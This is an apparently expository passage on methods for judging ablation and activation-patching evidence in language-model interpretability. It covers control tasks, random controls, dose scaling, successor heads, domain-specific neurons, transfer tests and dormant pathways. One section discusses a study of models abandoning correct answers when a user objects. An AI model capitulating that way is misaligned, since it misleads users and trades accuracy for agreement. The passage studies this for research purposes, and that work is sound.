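Comparing a behaviour with another task tests whether many tasks need the ablated part. For a fair comparison, the intact model should score well above the floor on both tasks, preferably by about the same margin. Li and Subramani followed circuits through the training of a small OLMo model and found it hard to interpret how much the circuits mattered, because the model's accuracy was near chance for most of training.

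In their main experiments, described earlier, most of the circuits of heads and MLP layers passed the random control but were barely specific to the task. This illustrates why ablating random parts can't replace testing on a second task.

The choice of task matters too. If a part handles numbers in general, it will look specific to addition when the control task is grammar. A control that differs from the claimed behaviour in only one respect is harder to pass. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used such a control to test whether language models contain features that detect ungrammatical sentences. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of them grammatical, and used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond more strongly to the ungrammatical one. If these features lower the probability of bad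 grammar, removing them should raise it. Hardy and Padó required three results:

1. Ungrammatical sentences become more probable, by more than when the same number of random features is removed.
2. Grammatical sentences hardly change, and change no differently than with random features.
3. Ungrammatical sentences benefit more than grammatical ones.

The first criterion rules out that removing just any features would have this effect. The second and third rule out a general change in the probabilities the model assigns to sentences.

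Hardy and Padó tested 13 grammatical phenomena in six models, which gives 78 combinations. Of these, 59 met the first criterion with a significant result, including at least six phenomena in every model. Someone who tested only this criterion could have reported grammar detectors that replicate across six models. But only seven combinations met the first two criteria, and only one met all three.

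Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 shows how the first criterion can mislead. Removing the selected features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263 on average, but it also raised that of grammatical sentences by 0.229. The features therefore seem to affect both kinds of sentence, and the ungrammatical ones only slightly more. Removing random features lowered the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.021, so a comparison based on ungrammatical sentences alone would make the selected features look like a detector.

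Two details make the overall result look somewhat worse for the hypothesis than it is. For irregular word forms in GPT-2, removing the selected features changed grammatical sentences by only 0.016, less than the 0.029 for random features. The phenomenon still failed the second criterion, apparently because the difference was statistically significant. The formula for the third criterion also requires the altered model to assign higher probability to ungrammatical sentences than to grammatical ones on average, so an ablation that greatly weakens the model's preference for grammatical sentences without reversing it will fail. Dropping the significance tests raises the number of combinations that meet the first two criteria to 15 and the number that meet all three to 4, which is still a small minority.

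### A part that should have no effect

Another control is to ablate something the researcher has reason to think is irrelevant. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil studied how often models reverse a correct answer when a user objects. For each of eight models, they looked for a direction that separated the cases where the model reversed its answer from those where it kept it. They accepted a direction if it beat directions fitted to shuffled labels and scored at least 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They then ablated two accepted directions and one rejected direction.

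| Model | Score | Accepted | Change in reversed answers (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | Yes | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | Yes | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | No | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Ablating the rejected direction had no significant effect, so Aamir and Bin Adil interpret the result in Qwen2.5-7B as the removal of a specific mechanism rather than general damage.

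The control is too weak to support that conclusion. Its interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, so ablating the rejected direction could have had as large an effect as ablating the accepted one. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, and a rough 95% interval for the difference is about −8 to +3 if we treat them as independent. The rejected direction also comes from another, much smaller model, which might respond differently to any ablation. That direction beat the shuffled labels, so it carries some information about capitulation, and a change in behaviour after ablating it wouldn't have proved generic disturbance either.

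A stronger control would ablate many irrelevant directions in Qwen2.5-7B itself, each removing about as much variance as the accepted direction. If none of them reduced reversals by close to 4.8 points, general damage would be a poor explanation.

The study has some other evidence against general damage, since the ablated Qwen2.5-7B committed to no answer in 1.5% of cases, down from 2.0% before ablation. But the comparison covers only questions that both the intact and the ablated model answered correctly before the user objected. This makes the two groups comparable but leaves out every question that the ablated model could no longer answer. The number of such questions would be a useful measure of the damage.

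### Graded doses

Zeroing a part gives a single measurement, often far outside the part's natural range. Changing its output by several amounts can reveal whether the behaviour responds within that range or fails only beyond it. The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, with +1 for a part's normal output and −1 for its output on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, allows us to calculate how large a dose an ablation delivers:

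λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint of the part's outputs on the two prompts, and Δ is its output on the partner prompt minus its output on the current one. For the earlier part that outputs 9 or 11, m is 10. When it outputs 9, Δ is 2 and zeroing it gives a dose of 10, because zero is ten times as far from the midpoint as either natural value. When it outputs 11, Δ is −2 and zeroing it gives −10. Replacing the output with its mean of 10 gives a dose of 0 in both cases.

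Mean ablation isn't always so mild. If a part's outputs on a pair of prompts are 9.9 and 10.1, and its average over the dataset is 10.5, the dose is 2(10 − 10.5) / 0.2 = −5. The replacement value is unremarkable, but the change is large compared with the normal difference between the part's outputs on those two prompts. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, the dose from mean ablation reached a magnitude of 5.1 on some pairs.

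Experiments on four language models that judged statements true or false suggest that large doses are a poor guide to small ones. The researchers changed the dose on one or two key neurons and measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the answer. Between doses of −1 and +1, these contributions followed nearly straight lines. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each part's range. Below −1 the response levelled off, so a line drawn through one extreme dose would have the wrong slope. This evidence comes from only one task.

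If a behaviour weakens steadily as the dose moves through the natural range, we don't need an off-distribution state to explain the effect. General damage is more likely if the behaviour stays normal throughout that range and then collapses. The neurons that Qin and colleagues found in Llama-3.3-70B are closer to the second pattern, since halving their values barely raised perplexity but multiplying them by 0.3 ruined the model.

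Even if a task responds smoothly to doses within the natural range, many other tasks may use the same part, because they could all weaken steadily together. Researchers can address this by including a control at each dose, either a control task or a comparison of the chosen parts with random ones. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes the second approach, using the number of zeroed heads as the dose and comparing the chosen heads with five random sets of the same size at every step.

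Such a series also lets researchers compare ablations that do equal general damage. Suppose that zeroing 20 chosen heads and zeroing 60 random heads both raise perplexity on ordinary text by 10%. If the claimed behaviour falls by 40 points with the chosen heads zeroed and by 5 with the random ones zeroed, general damage of that size can't explain the difference. The claim about adversarial robustness lacked such a comparison.

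### Can any control match on everything?

A critic could object that there is always another control to run, because every control differs from the original ablation in some way that could explain the effect. Random heads from the same layer may have smaller outputs than the ablated ones. A shuffled change of the same size points in a different direction, and if we matched the direction as well, the control would be the original ablation.

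A control only has to match the ablation on the property that would cause the effect under the rival explanation. If the rival explanation is that any large change at that place would do the same harm, the control must make an equally large change there, but it can point in a different direction. If the shuffled change does much less harm, that explanation is wrong. A critic who then argues that the difference in direction matters has proposed a new explanation, which needs its own support and can be tested with another control.

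*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares groups of features that share a concept with random groups matched for size, distribution over layers and eligibility for selection. The chosen features might still have more influence on the output than the random ones, which could explain a difference between the groups. The paper therefore also compares the chosen features with the most influential ones.

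Matching on more properties can make a control worse. If twelve heads in a layer share a computation and a researcher removes five of them, random control heads from the same layer will often belong to the same mechanism. Removing those heads will do similar harm, so the effect of removing a real mechanism will look like general damage. When a layer-matched control does similar harm, researchers therefore need to compare the two ablations on an unrelated task before they can interpret the result.

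The objection does hold for rival explanations that nobody has thought of. No list of controls can exclude them, just as the twelve models of group selection couldn't reveal the assumptions their makers overlooked. This is a reason to use controls with different weaknesses, and to say which alternatives were ruled out instead of calling a result controlled.

### A procedure for reading a new paper

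The order of these steps matters, because a failure at an early step can make the later results meaningless.

1. **Identify the claim.** Decide whether the paper claims that the behaviour depends on the part, that the part matters more for this behaviour than for others, or that the part performs a named computation. Steps 2 to 5 bear on the first claim and steps 6 to 8 on the second. The third also needs evidence from outside ablation.
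2. **Check what the code removes.** For an attention head, find out whether the ablation comes before or after the output matrix. If the paper doesn't say and the code isn't public, treat the identity of the head as uncertain.
3. **Check how the researchers chose the part.** If they used the same data to choose it and to measure its effect, expect the effect to be smaller on new data.
4. **Look at the replacement value.** If the paper reports only zero ablation, look for the part's average output. If that average is far from zero, the result may come from a missing constant, and it needs mean or resample ablation before it can support much.
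5. **Look for a floor or a ceiling.** Compare the damaged score with guessing, and look for a continuous measure such as log-probability. If the model is guessing, the size of the drop means little.
6. **Examine the random control.** Note what the researchers matched and how many random sets they drew. If they matched only by number, ask whether the chosen parts have larger outputs or lie in earlier layers. With a single draw, the comparison could easily come out differently next time.
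7. **Find out what else got worse.** Look for perplexity on ordinary text and for a control task that the intact model does well. If the paper reports only the claimed behaviour, it has no evidence of specificity, however many models it covers.
8. **Look for smaller doses.** An effect that begins within the part's natural range is harder to attribute to an off-distribution state than one that appears only when the part is at zero.
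9. **Name the best remaining rival.** Write down the most plausible explanation that the paper's controls leave open, and the experiment that would exclude it. If that experiment is cheap and the paper omits it, accept only the part of the claim that would still be true if the rival were correct.

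## When replication across models does support a mechanism

A reader who applied these nine steps rigorously would downgrade many replicated findings, and someone who values replication could fairly object that the steps are too strict.

### The case for replication

One defence of replicated ablation results is that they establish a causal fact, whatever explains it. If zeroing a part ruins ten models, those models depend on that part having something like its normal value, and any correct account of how they work has to explain why. Recording their activations alone wouldn't establish this. Ablation results can also help researchers choose what to study. Sun and colleagues found that zeroing a few values out of about 40,000 could destroy LLaMA2-7B's performance, which was a good reason to find out what those values do.

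Another defence is that networks that learn the same task from similar text may well arrive at similar solutions, an idea known as the universality hypothesis. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Successor Heads* that if the hypothesis is true, close study of small models may be the best way to understand large ones. Otherwise, researchers need methods that work on large models directly.

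Suppose the hypothesis is largely true, and someone has traced a mechanism in detail in one model. Repeating the whole study in nine other models might take years. A quick ablation in each, showing that the corresponding part matters for the same behaviour, seems a sensible way to extend the finding, because the first study supplies most of the evidence.

Defenders can also object that the demand for independence is too strict, because hardly any science would survive if shared ancestry or shared equipment made repeated results worthless. Biologists test drugs on a few inbred strains of mice, and laboratories around the world buy their instruments from the same manufacturers.

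The argument against replicated ablations doesn't require complete independence, which this last objection rightly says is too much to ask. Results with a common source of error can still support a conclusion if that error wouldn't have produced them. Suppose ten expeditions carry thermometers that read two degrees too high, and all ten find that water boils at a lower temperature further up a mountain. The fault raises every reading by the same amount, so it can't explain the fall with altitude. If the expeditions had reported only that water boils at 102°C at sea level, the fault would explain their agreement completely. A drop in performance after zeroing is like the 102°C reading, because general damage could produce it in every model.

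The other two defences are weaker than they seem. If a part is necessary in ten models, then all ten depend on it, but it may not perform the claimed computation. The argument from universality works only if the quick ablations could have given a different result. If the mechanism involves a head in the first layer, for example, removing similar heads from the other nine models would probably harm them even if they had learned to do the task in another way.

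Replication therefore supports a mechanism when general damage would be unlikely to produce the repeated result. In the earlier calculation with invented probabilities, three selective results supported the mechanism far more strongly than any number of drops in performance. A real example is the difference between setting massive activations to zero and setting them to their average. It recurred in models from several developers, and in each it suggests that zeroing does damage by removing a constant.

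### Attention heads that count

Gould and colleagues looked for attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They began with the models' weights and not with an ablation. For each head, they calculated what it would contribute to the output if it attended only to a given token:

scores = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E(token))

Here W_E turns the token into a vector, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer, W_OV is the matrix the head applies to whatever it attends to, and W_U turns the result into a score for every possible next token. A head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher score than any other day. A successor head is one that passes it for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including months, letters and the numbers up to 200.

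The test removes nothing from the model, so general damage can't explain why a head passes. Luck is also unlikely to explain it, because a head that ranked the tokens at random would pick the right successor for only about one day in seven and one number in 200. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head scored eight times as high as the next best. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The test is also a better way to match heads across models than comparing attention patterns, because it identifies heads by what they would write. Xu's rule, based on where heads attend, had picked five first-layer heads in OLMo for a similar task.

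A sparse autoencoder trained on the output of Pythia-1.4B's first MLP layer gave evidence of how these heads represent a position in a sequence. It found features that correspond to last digits, such as a feature for 2 that is active for "2", "32" and "February". If the head uses these features, subtracting the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 should make the head output "eighth", and it did.

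When the new digit was larger than the old one, such substitutions gave the predicted item in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numbers 20 to 29. A random choice of month would be right about 8% of the time. The method worked much worse when the new digit was smaller, because the head is biased towards later items in a sequence and the features don't capture that bias. It also failed for days and letters, so the account is incomplete even in this model. Gould and colleagues found the same last-digit pattern in Pythia-2.8B and a version of GPT-2 Medium, so the evidence for the features covers fewer models than the evidence for the heads.

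A head might be able to count without doing so in practice. To check, Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of ordinary text and replaced the head's output with its mean. They made the replacement at the end of the network, after the later layers had run with the head's normal output. No later layer received an off-distribution state, so the measured effect was the head's own contribution to the scores.

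Where the successor head improved the prediction, 38% of its total benefit came from text that continued a sequence, as measured by replacing its output with the mean. With resampled outputs, the figure was 33%. When the replacement could also affect later layers, the figures were 27% for the mean and 30% for resampling. The head therefore helps with similar text under both methods, but these shares don't show that the two ablations do equal harm. The comparison also covers only one model. In a separate test on 64 numbered lists and similar passages, the successor head contributed more to the right answer than any other head in every case.

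The same head also does other things. After "Microsoft Test Manager (", for instance, it helps the model predict "MT". In the resampling experiment, acronyms accounted for 11% of the head's benefit, and copying an earlier word for another 11%. The evidence supports the claim that separately trained models contain a head that can increment items in a sequence, but not that incrementing is all such a head does.

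### Damage that stays within one domain

Successor heads are an unusually clear case because researchers can read much of their function from the weights. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* makes a broader claim that depends more on ablation. It tests six models on 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) to find out whether each domain has its own neurons.

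Every problem came in two versions with different answers. "The keys on the table", for example, needs "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". For each neuron, the researchers calculated

importance = (value on the original − value on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer responds to a small change in the neuron. A neuron scores highly only if it distinguishes the two versions and the answer depends on it. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of the neurons that supported the right answer, between about 1,300 and 2,500 in each model.

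They then tested the neurons from one task on a different task. While the model worked on the second task, they used counterfactual ablation to set those neurons to their values from the alternative version of the same problem. If the neurons help decide the answer there too, the model should tend to switch to the wrong answer. The table gives the average drop over all domains for each model.

| Model | Drop on other tasks in the same domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
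|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 23.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.0 | 2.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 26.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-Large-123B | 23.1 | 2.7 |

As in Qwen2.5-32B alone, general damage explains this pattern poorly. The intact models averaged between 81% and 85% in every domain, so scores in the other domains had plenty of room to fall. Altering the language neurons affects language but has little effect on reasoning, while altering the formal reasoning neurons does the opposite. If language tasks were simply more fragile, their scores should have fallen whichever neurons the researchers altered.

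The size of the effect depends heavily on the replacement value. For the language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, mean ablation changed the drops from 19.6 points within the domain and 0.4 outside it to 6.2 and 0.6. Most of the 19.6-point drop therefore probably came from adding evidence for the wrong answer rather than removing evidence for the right one. The result is also weaker for social reasoning. Averaged over the six models, altering the social-reasoning neurons reduced performance by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

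The results from the six models support the claim that different neurons matter for different domains, but they don't show what the neurons compute. The researchers measured importance at the last token before the answer, so some of the neurons may help choose between kinds of answer instead of doing the reasoning. For example, the answers to many of the language tasks are singular and plural forms, while the answers to arithmetic tasks are numbers. The researchers also tested whether similar wording in the prompts could explain their groupings. Groups based on shared neurons matched the four domains better (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the best groups based on wording (0.39), but this test didn't compare the answers.

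### Moving an activation into another prompt

A transfer test checks a more precise prediction. If a head carries the instruction to add, copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Random damage can make the model fail at subtraction in many ways, but it will seldom make the model output the sum.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied this test to heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B that had already passed three other tests. The prompts asked for arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates or times. Zeroing the heads damaged the behaviour, a simple classifier could read the task from their activations, and restoring the original activations repaired the damage. Many researchers would take these three results together as good evidence of a head's role.

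The heads in the table had most of their effect while the model was reading the prompt, so they were promising places to look for a stored instruction. The last column shows how much the log-probability changed for the answer that a successful transfer should have produced.

| Model and task | Damage repaired by restoring the head in the prompt | Change after transfer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 82% | +1.209 |
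| Llama, digits | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison (layer 8) | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison (layer 6) | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |

Only the first result looks like a success. In that experiment, the activation came from a prompt about adding to a clock time and went into a prompt about subtracting from a clock time. But when the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target, the source prompt's answer gained even more, 1.338 nats. The head seems to have carried over a lot of general information about the source prompt and nothing specific to addition. Without this control, it would have been easy to conclude that the head stores the operation.

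Dependence, readable information and successful repair recurred in all three models, so someone who stopped there could have reported a well-replicated mechanism. But in each model, the heads that Quirke tested for transfer failed that test.

The failures don't prove that no head stores an operation. Quirke ran the full test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and it isn't clear that the method would detect a stored operation. In Qwen, adding a vector already known to represent a task raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the vector never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Since the prompts in the main experiment specified an operation, the model may have followed the prompt even if the copied activation encoded a different operation.

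A second study got a specific answer to transfer in four models. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Suppose a prompt gives five examples of repeating a word, followed by a new word. They replaced the activations at the examples' outputs with averages from prompts whose examples put words in capitals. If the task transfers, the model should write the new word in capitals instead of repeating it.

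In Llama-3.2-3B this happened in 94% of 50 trials, and in 96% when they replaced the activations at every token of the examples. The intervention worked best about 30% of the way through the network. In a repeat on four models, with ten trials each, it succeeded 90% of the time in Llama-3.2-3B, 60% in Llama-3.2-1B, 90% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 40% in Gemma-2-2B. Activations from random sources and noise of the same size never succeeded, although the paper doesn't report these controls separately for each model.

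Even the 40% in Gemma is much better evidence than a 40% loss of accuracy after an ablation would be. But with ten trials, the true rate in Gemma could be from about 17% to 69%, so we shouldn't read much into the differences between the models.

Ablating single positions would not have revealed this. A classifier could identify the task perfectly at the last token of the examples, but zeroing that position in a middle layer did no harm, and replacing it alone did not transfer the task at any of the 28 layers. The information seems to be spread over all the examples, so the model does not need any single one.

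The effect is still narrow. In Llama-3.2-3B, only seven of 56 task pairs transferred at least half the time, and the average transfer rate was 16.7%. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the activations carry a template for the form of the output rather than the identity of the task, partly because putting words in capitals didn't transfer to a version of the same task that added a full stop.

Two results are problems for this interpretation. Transfer from capitals to repetition was among the most successful, although one task outputs one word and the other outputs two, which are different templates in Cheng and Zhang's notation. The order of the activations also mattered less than their text suggests. They report no transfer after shuffling the positions, but their table gives 55% for capitals to repetition. In all four models, then, activations at the examples can determine which task the model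 performs, but these results don't establish what the activations represent.

### The right answer by a dormant route

Even a specific answer can come from a dormant pathway like the one in Grant and colleagues' small network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when researchers patch an activation along only one direction.

Suppose part of a model's state has two coordinates. The first differs between two prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second would change the answer if it were nonzero, but it is always 0 on natural inputs. Let the state be (0, 0) on the current prompt and (2, 0) on the other. Replacing the whole current state with the other one changes only the first coordinate, so the answer stays the same.

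Now patch only along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The component of (2, 0) along v is √2, and that of (0, 0) is 0, so the patch adds

√2 · v = (1, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, and the answer changes. Only one half of v responds to the difference between the prompts, and that half doesn't affect the answer. The patch connects it to the other half, which affects the answer but normally doesn't respond to anything. A researcher who saw the answer change would probably conclude instead that v carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

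The altered state needn't look extreme. The patch in this example has length √2, shorter than the distance of 2 between the two natural states. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that, in general, a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the states. This is one reason distance from natural states was a poor guide in Liu and Chen's experiments.

The problem also occurs in a real model. *Whose Effect Is It?* recounts an example from Makelov and colleagues' work on indirect object identification. Patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the layer's entire output increased it by 8%. The abstract of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports a second example, in factual recall, and argues that dormant pathways should be common in practice.

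If dormant routes are common, replication alone gives little protection, because a method that searches each model for a direction with the desired effect could find a dormant route in every one. Comparing the effect of patching the direction with that of patching the whole state is a useful but not decisive check. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state.

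Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the reported cases to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The disagreement is narrower than it appears, since Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method but call for additional evidence that a direction is faithful.

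In the two main transfer experiments, Quirke moved whole head activations and Cheng and Zhang replaced whole vectors. Because neither patched a single direction, they could not create an unnatural combination within a vector, but they could still create one between the parts they changed and the parts they left alone. When a transfer succeeds, researchers should therefore also show that the same activations affect the answer in unaltered runs, as Gould and colleagues did by measuring the successor head's own contribution on ordinary text.

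### What a failed replication shows

GPT-2 Large has no successor head, which counts against the idea that every language model has one. This doesn't undermine the finding in Pythia-1.4B, because the evidence for it comes from that model's own weights and behaviour. GPT-2 Large can presumably continue a simple sequence, and it may do so with several heads that each contribute a little.

Networks with the same design and training data can still learn different solutions. Quirke trained three small transformers to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of each result, and all three learned to do it perfectly. In one, swapping the activation at the operation symbol changed the answer to match in 97% of cases. The other two had no such compact store. Large models from different developers can differ even more. Xu found that the same four behaviours depended on different heads in three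 models.

A failure to replicate can support a finding when the second model can't do the task. The modularity study repeated its search for shared neurons in GPT-2 small, which could do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. The search separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. If the choice of tasks or the selection method had created the original four groups, the same groups should have appeared in GPT-2 small, so this failure supports the original finding.

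The support is weaker than the researchers claim. The pattern in GPT-2 small was about half as strong as in the weakest of the large models (0.37 against 0.68 on their own standardised measure), not an order of magnitude weaker, as they say. They also tested only which neurons the tasks shared and did not repeat the ablations.

Quirke tried to change the operation inside longer calculations, such as (a + b) × c, by adding a direction to Qwen's activations. The intervention passed its preliminary checks, but the model gave the predicted answer in none of the 32 trials each way. If the true success rate were 10.9%, 32 failures in a row would happen about 2.5% of the time, so the result excludes a large effect but not a small one. Other failures show nothing because the experiment itself didn't work. In Llama, the same experiment failed its checks before Quirke had added anything, so Quirke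 rightly counts it neither for nor against the claim.

Before treating a failed replication as evidence, we need to know whether the second model can do the task and whether the method can detect a known effect in that model. If both hold, the failure limits how widely the claim applies, but usually leaves the claim about the first model intact. The exception is a claim that explains the first model's behaviour by a feature the second model also has. For example, Phi-4 has massive activations, but its performance barely drops when they are set to zero. Huge values in the residual stream therefore can't be enough to make a model fragile, so an account that explains LLaMA2's collapse by those values alone is incomplete.
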